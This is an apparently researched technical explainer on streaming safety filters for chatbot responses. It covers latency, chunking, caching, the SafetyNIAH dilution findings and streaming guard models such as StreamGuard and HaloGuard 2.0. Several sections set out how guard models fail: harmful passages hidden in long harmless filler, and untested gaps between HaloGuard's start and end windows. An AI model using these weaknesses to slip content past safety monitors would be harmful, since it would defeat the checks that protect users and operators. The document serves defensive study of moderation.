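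If the filter holds text back instead, a guard model slower than the generator makes the user wait. Yu and colleagues simulated this delay for sentence-sized chunks by replaying responses at different speeds, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. If the generator pauses for each of the 16 checks, the response takes 576 milliseconds longer. If the checks run while the generator writes the next sentence, only the last check adds delay, so the response takes 36 milliseconds longer at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the generator writes ten tokens in about 31 milliseconds, so the guard model falls slightly behind on each chunk and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. The simulation uses the same time for every check, which is reasonable for 160-token responses but would underestimate the delay for a filter that rereads thousands of tokens.

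A guard model that keeps pace with one response can still require a lot of computation when it monitors many. At 9.5 milliseconds per decision, the 8B guard model takes 19 seconds to judge 2,000 tokens one by one. In the capacity example, the machine reads the same 2,000 tokens in a tenth of a second because it processes 200 at a time and doesn't reload all the model's parameters for each token. A server can recover much of this efficiency by processing tokens from many responses together. Lenin and colleagues, for example, report 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream for 64 simultaneous responses. Probes don't need a second language model, but they still add delay. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports about 2.3 milliseconds per output token.

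### Choosing chunk size, carry-over and caching

Smaller chunks shorten both the initial wait and the exposure. The table applies the same assumptions to chunks of 200 and 50 tokens, for a 2,000-token response with a 500-token prompt.

| Chunk size | Earlier response text | Tokens processed | Cache kept between checks | First visible token if the filter holds text back | Further text shown before the verdict if it doesn't |
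|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 tokens | 7,450 | none | 4.4 s | up to about 200 tokens |
| 200 | whole prefix, reread | 16,000 | none | 4.4 s | up to about 200 tokens |
| 200 | whole prefix, cached | 2,500 | up to 313 MiB | 4.4 s | up to about 200 tokens |
| 50 | 50 tokens | 23,950 | none | 1.4 s | up to about 50 tokens |
| 50 | whole prefix, reread | 61,000 | none | 1.4 s | up to about 50 tokens |
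| 50 | whole prefix, cached | 2,500 | up to 313 MiB | 1.4 s | up to about 50 tokens |

The last column applies only to violations that the filter catches.

Without a cache, reducing the chunk size from 200 to 50 tokens more than triples the tokens the guard model processes. With a cache, the total stays the same, but the guard model runs 40 times instead of ten, and each run has some fixed overhead. A cache is therefore most useful to a developer who wants frequent checks. Raising the carry-over adds little delay while the machine has spare capacity, but each extra token adds one token of computation at almost every check.

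A longer lookback lowers throughput if the filter rereads the prefix without a cache. It also lowers throughput when memory is the limiting factor. For example, capacity is 131 responses with a full cache, compared with 271 with a short window and a cached prompt. A provider whose windowed filter already caches the prompt will therefore probably lose some capacity by caching the whole response as well.

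A longer lookback can increase throughput if the windowed filter rereads a long prompt at every check. Suppose users paste in documents and the average prompt has 4,000 tokens. On the example machine, the short window then supports 18 simultaneous responses and the full cache supports 54, so the longer lookback triples throughput. With a 500-token prompt and 4,000-token responses, the short window supports 107 and the full cache only 72, because the larger caches fill the memory. If nearly all responses fit into the first chunk, there is nothing to carry over and the lookback setting doesn't affect throughput.

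## Why a classifier can get worse when it reads more

An operator with enough memory to cache every response can give the guard model the whole prefix at each check. The guard model then has all the evidence about Marta, but it may miss a dangerous instruction that it would have caught in a 250-token window, because that instruction is now a small part of a long text.

### Hiding a harmful passage in harmless text

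Chen and colleagues measured this loss with SafetyNIAH, short for "safety needle in a haystack". The needle is a short prompt or response from one of 17 existing safety benchmarks, and it keeps its original label, safe or unsafe. The haystack is text from English Wikipedia, minus every passage that any of several guard models flagged. The researchers placed the needle at the beginning, the end or one of three points in between, and added enough haystack to bring the text to one of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. The guard model is right if it gives the whole text the needle's label.

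The benchmark has 30,400 texts (19,200 user prompts and 11,200 responses), so most of its results combine input and output moderation. The researchers ran 13 guard models on it. They ran two of these, both versions of Qwen3Guard, in both strict and loose modes, which gave 15 sets of results.

| Guard model | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
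|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B (strict) | 84.6% | 79.8% | 68.7% | 18.4% | 78.5% | 95.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| Average of all 15 | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 23.0% | 86.7% | 88.0% |

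Average unsafe recall falls by 50 percentage points over the whole range. Few chatbot responses have 32,000 words, but the average has already dropped by 12 points at 1,024 words, or roughly 1,400 tokens. At that length, recall has fallen by two points for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and by 28 for Llama Guard 3.

Safe recall, the share of safe texts that the guard model passes, changed by only 1.3 points on average, because larger rises and falls offset each other. (The researchers describe the average change as a fall, but the rows of their table average out to a rise.) Safe recall rose in 11 of the 15 sets of results, as one would expect if long texts push guard models towards answering "safe" whatever the needle contains. It fell in the other four, where between 6.5% and 39.7% of the outputs at the greatest length were not valid verdicts. The researchers counted those outputs as errors, so part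 of WildGuard's collapse came from failing to answer in the required format.

A lower threshold for long texts might recover some of the lost recall. The published figures come from each guard model's normal verdicts, so they don't show how much.

Detection also depends on where the needle is. In responses, guard models found it most often at the very beginning, at every length. In texts of 8,192 and 16,384 words, they detected a needle at the end of a response about as poorly as one in the middle. This is a problem for streaming, because a filter that rereads the whole prefix always has the newest passage at the end.

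### Is it the length or the dilution?

Adding filler makes the text longer and also shrinks the needle's share of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of 8,800 texts in which copies of the unsafe needle fill the whole text. These texts are as long as the others but have no filler to dilute the harmful content.

| Filler | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Change |
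|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Copies of the needle | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

(The first row starts higher than the average in the previous table because it counts each guard model once, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode.)

If length alone caused the misses, both rows should fall by about the same amount. The researchers conclude that dilution is the main cause. Recall for responses supports this conclusion, since it was 83.5% when the needle made up at least half of the words and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%.

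The control doesn't exactly separate the effects of dilution and length, though. Repetition removes the dilution, but it also puts hundreds of copies in the text, including one at each end. A guard model that handles long texts badly might still detect one of them, so 17.9 points may understate the effect of length.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) provides further evidence that length does harm by itself. In its tests, the performance of five general language models on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. Performance fell by a similar amount when that information came directly before the question. The tests did not cover moderation, but a guard model built on a language model could well have the same weakness.

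### From attention to verdict

Attention offers an explanation of dilution. When a guard model is about to give its verdict, each attention head distributes weights over all the tokens in the input, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a harmful passage has $m$ tokens, the filler has $f$ tokens, and a head gives each harmful token $w$ times the weight of a filler token. The passage then receives

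$$\frac{mw}{mw+f}$$

of the head's attention. With 100 harmful tokens and $w=20$, that is 93% if there are 150 tokens of filler, 33% if there are 4,000 and 5% if there are 40,000. The head favours the harmful passage just as strongly in all three cases, but the filler outweighs it by sheer quantity.

Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in six guard models. As the text grew 128-fold, from 256 to 32,768 words, the needle's average share of attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting level. When copies of the needle filled the text, its share rose instead.

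The guard model then computes one score for "unsafe" and one for "safe", and the higher score decides the verdict. On the long texts, the lead of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in all six guard models, and in several it often turned negative, which changed the verdict to "safe". There was no such general shift with copies of the needle. The researchers also found that, after adjusting for length, attention, score and recall were correlated across the 48 combinations of guard model and length. They describe this as consistent with their explanation but not proof of cause, which is fair because all 48 points come from the same six models.

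An intervention gives stronger evidence. The six guard models flagged 47.8% of unsafe texts of 8,192 words or more. When the researchers hid everything except the needle and the guard model's own instructions, the figure rose to 70.2%. When they hid the needle and left an equal amount of filler visible, it fell to 24.0%. Both shortened versions contain the same amount of text, so the improvement depends on keeping the needle, not just on reading less. The models flagged that 24.0% with no harmful passage visible, so some of their flags in the other two conditions may also be accidental.

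The researchers also found that the 5% of heads with the most attention on the needle account for between 28% and 52% of all attention to it. When they multiplied the attention to the needle by eight in a selected 5% of heads, recall rose by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads made no useful difference. The selected heads therefore contribute to the verdict, but strengthening them recovers far less recall than removing the filler does.

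### Splitting the text or sharpening attention

Chunked detection, the first of two remedies in the study, cuts the text into segments of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each one and flags the whole text if the model classifies any segment as unsafe. This is a fixed window without overlap, applied to a finished text. The needle again makes up a large share of the guard model's input.

The second remedy, attention-head sharpening, leaves the text whole and changes how selected heads distribute their weights. The researchers chose heads that consistently give the needle more weight than the filler at every length, then divided the scores behind those weights by a temperature $\tau$ below 1. This exaggerates the differences between weights, so $w$ in the formula above becomes $w^{1/\tau}$. With $\tau=0.5$, the factor of 20 becomes 400, and the harmful passage's share among 40,000 filler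 tokens rises from 5% to 50%. The method doesn't require the harmful passage's location, but it does require access to the guard model's internals, so it works only with open models.

The table gives averages for six guard models. The F1 scores and false positive rates are for one fixed setting of each method: 256-word segments, and 10% of the heads sharpened with $\tau=0.5$.

| Length in words | F1, unchanged | F1, chunked | False positive rate, chunked | F1, sharpened | Tokens processed, chunked | Tokens processed, sharpened |
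|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 73.8% | 79.2% | 20.8% | 80.4% | 1.97× | 1.55× |
| 4,096 | 59.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 74.2% | 2.86× | 1.65× |
| 16,384 | 49.2% | 78.3% | 39.1% | 65.4% | 2.88× | 1.74× |
| 32,768 | 40.2% | 78.1% | 45.4% | 56.2% | 2.94× | 1.76× |

The last two columns describe the version that Chen and colleagues recommend, which chooses the setting based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. This version first runs the guard model normally and applies the remedy only if the verdict isn't "unsafe", so even sharpening, which needs no extra text, takes more computation than one ordinary check.

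For a response of 1,024 words, sharpening does slightly better than chunking and takes less compute. For very long texts, chunking has a much higher F1 score, but it wrongly flags nearly half of the safe ones. Smaller segments raise the false positive rate, which reaches 75.5% at the greatest length with 64-word segments. False alarms accumulate in any filter that checks many windows, and they could be more frequent on real responses, because the researchers screened the filler text with guard models from the same group, leaving few harmless passages that look dangerous.

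F1 makes chunking look better than it would be in ordinary use, because 58% of the texts in SafetyNIAH are unsafe. On the held-out part of the benchmark, the recommended version of chunking raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, and sharpening raised it to 21.9%. If only one response in 100 were unsafe, chunking would produce about 2,900 false alarms per 10,000 responses, compared with 1,700 for the unchanged guard models. No provider could block responses with either false alarm rate, although safety benchmarks inflate both rates by including many deliberately misleading safe examples.

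Across five test sets, chunking raised scores by an average of 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6. Two of the five sets contain only attacks, so they don't measure false alarms. Most of the gains were in weak guard models. One NVIDIA model gained 40 points from chunking, while PolyGuard, which already handles long texts well, gained nothing.

On two sets of lengthened responses, sharpening appeared to reduce false positives, in one case from 24.9% to 15.8%. But the method never overturns a first verdict of "unsafe", so it can't have corrected ordinary false alarms. The drop probably came from cases where the first run produced an unreadable verdict, which counts as an error, and the second run produced a valid one.

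### Other tests of long inputs

Dilution also appears in an earlier, independent experiment. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three general language models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were harmful. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered both recall and precision. As in SafetyNIAH, the models generally found harmful sentences most reliably near the beginning of the list.

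The same experiment shows what the surrounding text is good for. Judging one sentence at a time, Llama 3 found 98.4% of the toxic comments in one dataset, but only 28.4% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. On two other datasets, when harmful sentences were rare, the model's overall score was slightly higher with the longer list than with single sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that some context helps the model to judge how much harm to expect. (The lists consist of unrelated sentences, so context can't help in the more obvious way, by explaining what a sentence means.)

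*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits the dilution account less well. The researchers added harmless Wikipedia passages to the user's query, as a chatbot with a search function would, and left the response unchanged. Across five guard models, this reversed 8.4% of the verdicts on responses. The researchers checked a sample of 150 reversals by hand and found that 64% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. But a single passage was enough to cause most of the reversals. For the least stable guard model, one passage reversed 12.4% of verdicts and eight reversed 15.5%. If dilution were the only cause, eight passages should have reversed many more verdicts than one.

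The two studies also report different effects of related filler. In SafetyNIAH, detection was 1.7 to 4.5 points better with filler on the needle's topic than with random filler. She et al. found that related passages reversed more verdicts on responses than random passages did in four of the five guard models. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because She et al. counted reversals both from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe.

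Classifiers may get worse on long text partly because their training examples were short. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a method that compares a language model's internal state after reading a prompt with its states for 100 labelled examples. Its AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, fell from 0.74 for prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.55 for prompts of more than 1,000. Guessing gives 0.5, and the measure doesn't depend on a threshold. The harmful topic ran throughout the long prompts, so harmless filler can't have been the main problem. Replacing the short labelled examples with long ones raised the 0.55 to 0.72. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also report that existing probes carry over poorly from short inputs to long ones.

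If the mismatch matters, training on long texts should help. *AprielGuard* describes a guard model trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and reports 96% unsafe recall, with a 1% false positive rate, on its own test of texts between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Recall fell to 78% when the model wrote out its reasoning first. These figures are the developer's own and come from 282 texts, with no published results for other guard models on this test and no comparison with short versions of the same texts. Still, they suggest that the collapse in SafetyNIAH isn't inevitable, as do GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's results there.

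### When the evidence is in two places

Every unsafe needle in SafetyNIAH is a local violation, which chunking is well suited to find. The benchmark doesn't test whether a guard model can connect Marta's name with her street 900 tokens later. A 256-word segment holds only about 340 tokens, so chunking alone would again miss the spread-out violations that the longer lookback was meant to catch.

The recommended version of chunking is safer in this respect because it keeps the first verdict on the whole text. If the model connects the two details in that first reading, the response is still flagged. But dilution may prevent this, because each detail takes up only a few tokens and the guard model has to give enough weight to both.

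Ronchetti's study includes a task of this kind, in which the method has to check an answer against a source passage earlier in the input. Combining scores from every 256th token raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.83 for detecting harmful content, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.56 on this task. All but the last of those scores come from points before the answer, so they can't reflect whether the passage supports it. The margins of error overlap and the method was already close to guessing, so the drop illustrates the problem but is not a reliable measure of it.

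*The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which language models monitor records of AI agents at work. The records have between 2 and 64 turns, and no single record contains enough information for a verdict, so accuracy on single records stayed at about 50% at every length. Given a pair of records and the rule to apply, some monitors were nearly perfect on short records. Two of the seven dropped to barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short records did not predict this. An operator who wants a guard model to connect distant passages therefore has to test that model at the full lookback it will have in use.

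## Guard models that keep the whole prefix

A guard model can use all of a response without rereading it at every check. Some recent guard models read each token once, store the results and return a new verdict after every token. Others run less often but still read the whole prefix. With either design, Marta's name is still available when her street appears. Whether the classifier uses it depends largely on its training, especially on how its developers labelled unfinished responses.

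### One reading, many verdicts

Before the chatbot starts to answer, the guard model reads its own instructions and the user's prompt into the attention cache. When the chatbot writes a token, the guard model processes only that token, and its last layer produces a list of numbers $h_t$, the hidden state, which represents the token in its context. A small additional layer called a classification head converts these numbers into a probability:

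$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

In HaloGuard 2.0, $h_t$ consists of 1,024 numbers and $W$ has one row for "safe" and one for "unsafe", so the head adds only about 2,000 weights to the model. The previous HaloGuard wrote its verdict out as text. Lenin and colleagues dropped that approach because writing a label after every response token would multiply the computation by the length of the label.

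The model is causal, meaning $h_t$ depends only on the prompt and the response up to token $t$. The lookback at token $t$ is therefore $t-1$ tokens. The formula has no chunk size or carry-over, so no chunk boundary can separate two passages.

Qwen3Guard-Stream works the same way but has separate heads for the prompt and the response. Each head predicts a severity level and a category of harm. The application sends the prompt to the guard model and the chatbot at the same time, so an operator can end the conversation before the chatbot has written anything.

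The lookback still has limits, because the cache has to fit into memory and every model has a maximum input length. In practice, the length of the training examples is often the tighter limit. Li and colleagues trained their Streaming Content Monitor on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, and HaloGuard 2.0's developers trained theirs on up to 2,048. A model can still process inputs longer than its training examples, but it wasn't trained on them, and guard models can lose much of their recall on long texts.

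Causal models are also efficient to train, because one pass over a 500-token response yields 500 verdicts. Training needs a label for each verdict, but most datasets have only one label for the whole response. The simplest solution is to copy that label to every token. Kavumba and colleagues object that a harmless opening such as "The" would then be labeled unsafe whenever the whole response was.

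### Labelling the harmful words

Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a label for each word. A language model first labels each sentence as harmful or benign. In a harmful sentence, content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives count as harmful, while words such as "of" and "the" count as benign. The researchers chose this grammatical rule after trying two other methods, inspecting the results by hand and rejecting both. One method looked for words to which an uncensored language model and its safety-trained version assign very different probabilities, and the other asked a strong language model to point out the harmful words.

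These labels describe the contribution of single words. If the sentence "mix the powder with the acid" is harmful, "mix" and "acid" would be labeled harmful, and "the" would be labeled benign even though it follows a harmful word. The researchers acknowledge that the rule can miss subtler harm that depends on meaning and context.

The Streaming Content Monitor learns from these word labels and from the label for the complete response. A third part of its training links the two. Let $c_{\text{hol}}$ be the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful and $c_{\text{tok}}$ the highest score of any token. The training maximizes

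$$1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}.$$

If the monitor assigns the response a 90% probability of being harmful but its highest token score is 0.2, this expression is only 0.28, and training pushes the scores towards agreement. If the highest token score is 0.95, the expression is about 0.96. The developers remove the response-level part after training, and users of the finished monitor don't need it.

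During generation, the monitor counts harmful tokens and stops the response when the count reaches a threshold $k$. When the researchers raised $k$ from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

The count covers the whole response, so ten harmful words can trigger the alarm whether they are scattered over 2,000 tokens or in one sentence. This makes the rule better suited to spread-out evidence than one that requires consecutive flags. But false flags also add up, so a monitor that wrongly marks one token in 500 will, on average, reach ten on a safe response of 5,000 tokens. In FineHarm, harmful responses easily reach the threshold, because the average response to a harmful prompt in that group has about 416 words, about 136 of them labeled harmful.

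The researchers tested the value of this training by comparing the monitor with ordinary classifiers built on the same Qwen2.5 models. They trained these classifiers on complete responses and ran them on both complete responses and growing prefixes.

| Model size | Ordinary classifier, complete response | Ordinary classifier, growing prefix | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95.7% | 88.8% | 95.6% |
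| 1.5B | 98.2% | 87.8% | 97.9% |
| 7B | 92.8% | 78.6% | 97.5% |

The figures are macro-F1 scores. On growing prefixes, the ordinary 7B classifier wrongly flagged 37% of benign responses, compared with 2% for the monitor, so training on unfinished text clearly helps here. The monitor's lead over the 7B classifier on complete responses is less convincing, because that classifier did worse than much smaller models in the same family, which suggests a problem with its training. The test examples also come from FineHarm, which would have excluded the choir history. The monitor could in principle give "Lane" a high score because of Marta's name 900 tokens earlier, but the dataset has no examples that would train it to do so.

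### Searching for the first unsafe token

The Qwen Team labels each token based on the text so far rather than the word alone. In each unsafe training response, it finds the first token at which the text becomes unsafe, then labels all earlier tokens safe and that token and all later ones unsafe.

In the first step of the search, several language models continue the response from each prefix, and the full-response version of Qwen3Guard classifies the results. A prefix passes if at least 85% of its continuations are unsafe or controversial, a threshold that agreed well with human judgements in a pilot experiment. In the second step, a large language model reads the prefix alone, with instructions to ignore what might follow, and decides whether it is already unsafe. The earliest token that passes both tests becomes the boundary.

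The judge is necessary because language models sometimes continue a harmless beginning in a harmful way. For example, nearly every continuation of "To build a bomb, first you must" might be dangerous, but the prefix contains no instructions yet, so using only the first test would put the boundary too early.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* evaluates streaming guard models with up to 8B parameters. In nearly 86% of ordinary responses, the first token these models flag falls within the sentence that annotators marked. When responses include the chatbot's reasoning, the models detect unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Their average scores in the report are only about two points below those of the full-response version, even though they must classify text before the response ends.

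### Forecasting the rest of the response

Kavumba and colleagues use similar continuations for a different purpose. Their model, StreamGuard (April 2026), predicts how harmful the finished response is likely to be. For a prompt $x$ and a prefix $y_{\le t}$, the ideal score is

$$V^*(x,y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim q(\cdot \mid x,y_{\le t})}\left[\mathcal{O}(x,\,y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde y)\right].$$

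Here $\tilde y$ is a possible continuation, $q$ is the distribution from which it comes, and $\|$ means that the continuation follows the prefix. The judge $\mathcal{O}$ gives the completed response a score between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all continuations. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the researchers sample $M$ continuations and use their mean score:

$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{O}\left(x,\,y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde y^{(m)}\right).$$

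To prepare StreamGuard's training data, four language models (two Llama and two Qwen) each generate four continuations of a prefix, making 16 in all. The full-response Qwen3Guard-8B judges them. In use, StreamGuard predicts the average directly from the prefix, without generating any continuations.

A worked example with invented numbers uses the choir history and a judge that applies the policy about Marta. The judge scores a response 1 if it reveals all three details and 0 otherwise.

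| The prefix ends with | Continuations that break the policy | Forecast | First-unsafe-token label | Label of the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's name | 1 of 16 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| the hospital | 4 of 16 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| "and she lives on" | 14 of 16 | 0.88 | 0 | 1 |
| "Mill Lane" | 16 of 16 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, 88% of the continuations break the policy, which is enough to meet Qwen3Guard's first test. The judge that reads only the prefix should still label it safe, because the street hasn't appeared yet. The 88% forecast is imprecise, because 16 samples leave a standard error of about eight percentage points at this level and about eleven at a risk of 25%.

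Copying the final label to each prefix, as in the last column, is in effect a forecast from a single sample, because the actual response is one possible continuation of each of its prefixes. If 1,000 training responses begin with "The" and 300 of them end up unsafe, the usual loss function, cross-entropy, teaches the classifier to predict 0.3 for that opening. Copying the final label therefore doesn't have to make "The" look dangerous. But a longer prefix usually occurs only once in the training data, so its label reflects one outcome. StreamGuard's 16 continuations give a much better estimate for that prefix.

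### What forecasting improves

The published comparison pits StreamGuard-8B against Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in strict mode.

| Measure | StreamGuard-8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on six response benchmarks | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Flagged by the end of the marked sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Missed in the timing test | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False positive rate on XSTest responses | 4.5% | 4.6% |

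In the timing test, StreamGuard misses about 40 responses and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. Their false positive rates are nearly equal, so StreamGuard is unlikely to be missing fewer simply because it flags more responses overall. But about half of its gain in average F1 comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, and Qwen3Guard-Stream does better on HarmBench.

Besides their labels, the two systems differ in base model and training data. StreamGuard-8B starts from a Llama model and Qwen3Guard-Stream from a Qwen model, and StreamGuard's training data include the official training sets of three of the six response benchmarks. A direct test of forecasting would train the same model on the same responses twice, once with forecasts and once with first-unsafe-token labels. The published variations on StreamGuard don't include that comparison, so the 1.5-point difference is evidence that forecasting works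 well, but not that it works better than first-unsafe-token labels.

The forecast depends on the choice of continuations. In the timing test, StreamGuard flags 93.8% of the unsafe responses on time when the continuations all come from one Llama model, and 85.9% when they all come from one Qwen model. Using the worst of the 16 scores as the target instead of the average raises the on-time share to 95.1%, but it also raises the false positive rate from 4.5% to 6.8% and lowers average F1 to 79.0.

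An operator's chatbot may also continue a text differently from the four models in the training setup. A cautious chatbot might write "and she lives on the north side of the city" where the others name the street. The forecast of 0.88 would be too high for that chatbot, and the filter would stop harmless responses.

Each forecast is tied to a piece of text rather than to a position in one model's list of tokens, so another model can learn from the same forecasts even if it splits words differently. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, trained this way, missed only 3.5% of the responses in the timing test.

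### Breaches that build up

A first-unsafe-token label can represent some violations that build up over a long response. A breach of the rule about Marta or of the limit on copied words is complete at a specific token, where the label changes from 0 to 1 and stays there. The label is precise in these cases, although the classifier needs a long lookback to find that token.

Other breaches have no such moment. Suppose a 20-paragraph answer on taxes becomes more and more one-sided. The response up to paragraph 12 differs little from the response up to paragraph 13, but an annotator has to label one safe and the other unsafe. Two careful annotators could easily choose different paragraphs. The Qwen Team had a milder version of this problem in its timing test and asked annotators to mark sentences because they rarely agreed on individual tokens. A forecast can instead rise from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.6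 as the remaining text becomes less likely to restore the balance.

Forecasts can also fall. In the story about the fraudulent doctor, the forecast might be 0.6 after his speech and 0.05 once the narrator calls him a swindler. A filter that holds the speech back to wait for an explanation could use this drop as the signal to release it. A label that stays unsafe after the boundary gives the filter no such signal. (The label may never become unsafe in this case, because the Qwen Team searches for a boundary only in responses that are unsafe as a whole.)

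But a single number can't distinguish a text that is already somewhat harmful from a harmless one that may become harmful. After "and she lives on", StreamGuard's score of 0.88 means that most continuations would identify Marta, not that the text already has. By that estimate, a filter that stops at 0.5 wrongly ends two of 16 such responses. The early alarm is useful mainly when users see each token as soon as it is generated, since a filter that holds text back can wait to see whether the street name appears.

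Both methods also depend on the model that judges the continuations. If the judge labels the complete choir history safe, the Qwen Team's search finds no boundary and every forecast is 0. A classifier trained on those labels learns to ignore the violations that its long lookback would let it detect. A developer who wants to enforce the rule about Marta therefore has to check first that the judge can apply it to complete responses.

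### A cache that grows in only six layers

HaloGuard 2.0 is a hybrid model with 0.8 billion parameters and 24 layers. Eighteen of the layers are recurrent, and each keeps a fixed-size table of numbers that it updates with every new token. The other six are full-attention layers, which store keys and values for every token. Only those six use more memory as the response grows, so the growing part of the cache is a quarter of what 24 attention layers of the same shape would need.

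A recurrent layer has no fixed lookback, because anything in the response can affect its table. But new text may blur old details, and a table of fixed size can't keep every fact in a very long response. The model's six full-attention layers can still compare a new token directly with any earlier one.

Its training labels resemble those of Qwen3Guard-Stream, with tokens marked safe before the onset and unsafe from there on. The developers weighted tokens within 16 positions of the onset three to five times as heavily as the others, so that the model would learn when to raise an alarm. For their corrective data, they generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, which makes the onset exact but also means that the harmful part usually begins at a clean break. A classifier can learn to recognize such a break from the text around it, without combining two harmless passages.

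The filter turns the token probabilities into a decision with a two-part rule. It raises the alarm if

$$p_t \ge 0.975 \quad\text{or}\quad \min(p_{t-1},p_t) \ge 0.70.$$

Scores of 0.60, 0.72, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71 trigger the alarm at the fifth token, because the last two both exceed 0.70. A single score of 0.98 triggers it immediately. Lenin and colleagues include the single-token condition because a harmful answer may be only one to three tokens long, and a rule that requires a long run of high scores could not catch it. The verdict does not change after the alarm is triggered.

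The rule uses only two neighbouring scores, but each score can reflect the entire prefix. If the model connects Marta's street with her name, two high scores on "Mill Lane" are enough to trigger the rule. If the model gives moderately suspicious passages 0.65 each, they never trigger it, however many there are. Li and colleagues' count of harmful tokens would register these passages if the threshold for a single token were below 0.65.

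HaloGuard 2.0's developers report that with this rule it reaches an average F1 of 83.6 on the six response benchmarks, compared with 81.0 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested them on the other, the average was still 83.3. In their results, the model is weakest on WildGuardTest, where it misses 30% of the unsafe responses.

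### What 0.37 milliseconds means

On an H100, HaloGuard 2.0 takes 23.7 milliseconds to read one new token from each of 64 responses in a single step. Dividing that time by 64 gives its figure of 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream. The lower figure is the right one for calculating how many processors a provider needs, since one H100 can judge about 2,700 tokens per second.

For an individual user, each verdict still takes 23.7 milliseconds. At one token per step, the guard model reads about 42 tokens per second from each response, so it would be about 310 tokens behind by the time a chatbot had written 2,000 tokens at 50 per second. The figure for 64 streams, which Lenin and colleagues describe as the relevant one in deployment, is relevant to cost but not to delay. They say that most of the time for a single stream goes into starting the calculations, and that a standard optimization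 they didn't use would reduce it substantially.

The time per step hardly changed as the response grew. It was 22.6 milliseconds after 128 response tokens, 22.2 after 512 and 22.8 after 1,024. The developers attribute this to the recurrent layers. The high starting time probably also masks some growth in the time spent in the attention layers, and the measurements end at a total of about 1,536 tokens, including the prompt.

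### One window at each end

When a response exceeds its training length, HaloGuard 2.0 falls back on two windows, one from the start of the response and one that finishes at its end. Where the two overlap, it uses the higher score for each token. The developers added the second window because an attacker could otherwise put the harmful part after a long stretch of filler.

The limit of 2,048 tokens applies to the whole input. If the instructions and prompt take 512 tokens, as in the speed test, each window has room for 1,536 response tokens. The table shows the effect on responses of different lengths, assuming both windows include the instructions and prompt. The last column gives the chance that two randomly placed tokens never appear in the same window.

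| Response length | Start window | End window | Tokens that neither window contains | Random pairs never read together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1–1,500 | not needed | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1–1,536 | 465–2,000 | 0 | 11% |
| 3,000 | 1–1,536 | 1,465–3,000 | 0 | 48% |
| 5,000 | 1–1,536 | 3,465–5,000 | 1,928 | 81% |

Suppose each window holds $w$ tokens of a response that is $N$ tokens long. If $N$ is between $w$ and $2w$, the two windows cover the whole response, but neither contains both a passage from the first $N-w$ tokens and a passage from the last $N-w$. If $N$ is greater than $2w$, the windows also leave a gap in the middle, where even a plainly forbidden sentence can go unread.

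The choir history avoids this problem at 2,000 tokens if the name is at token 50 and the street at token 950, since the start window contains both. If the street is at token 1,950, no window contains both. Even passages that are close together can be split. In a 3,000-token response, a name at token 1,400 and a street at token 1,600 are only 200 tokens apart, but the start window ends before the street and the end window begins after the name. A sliding window of the same size with a stride of 768 tokens would always include both passages in at least one window.

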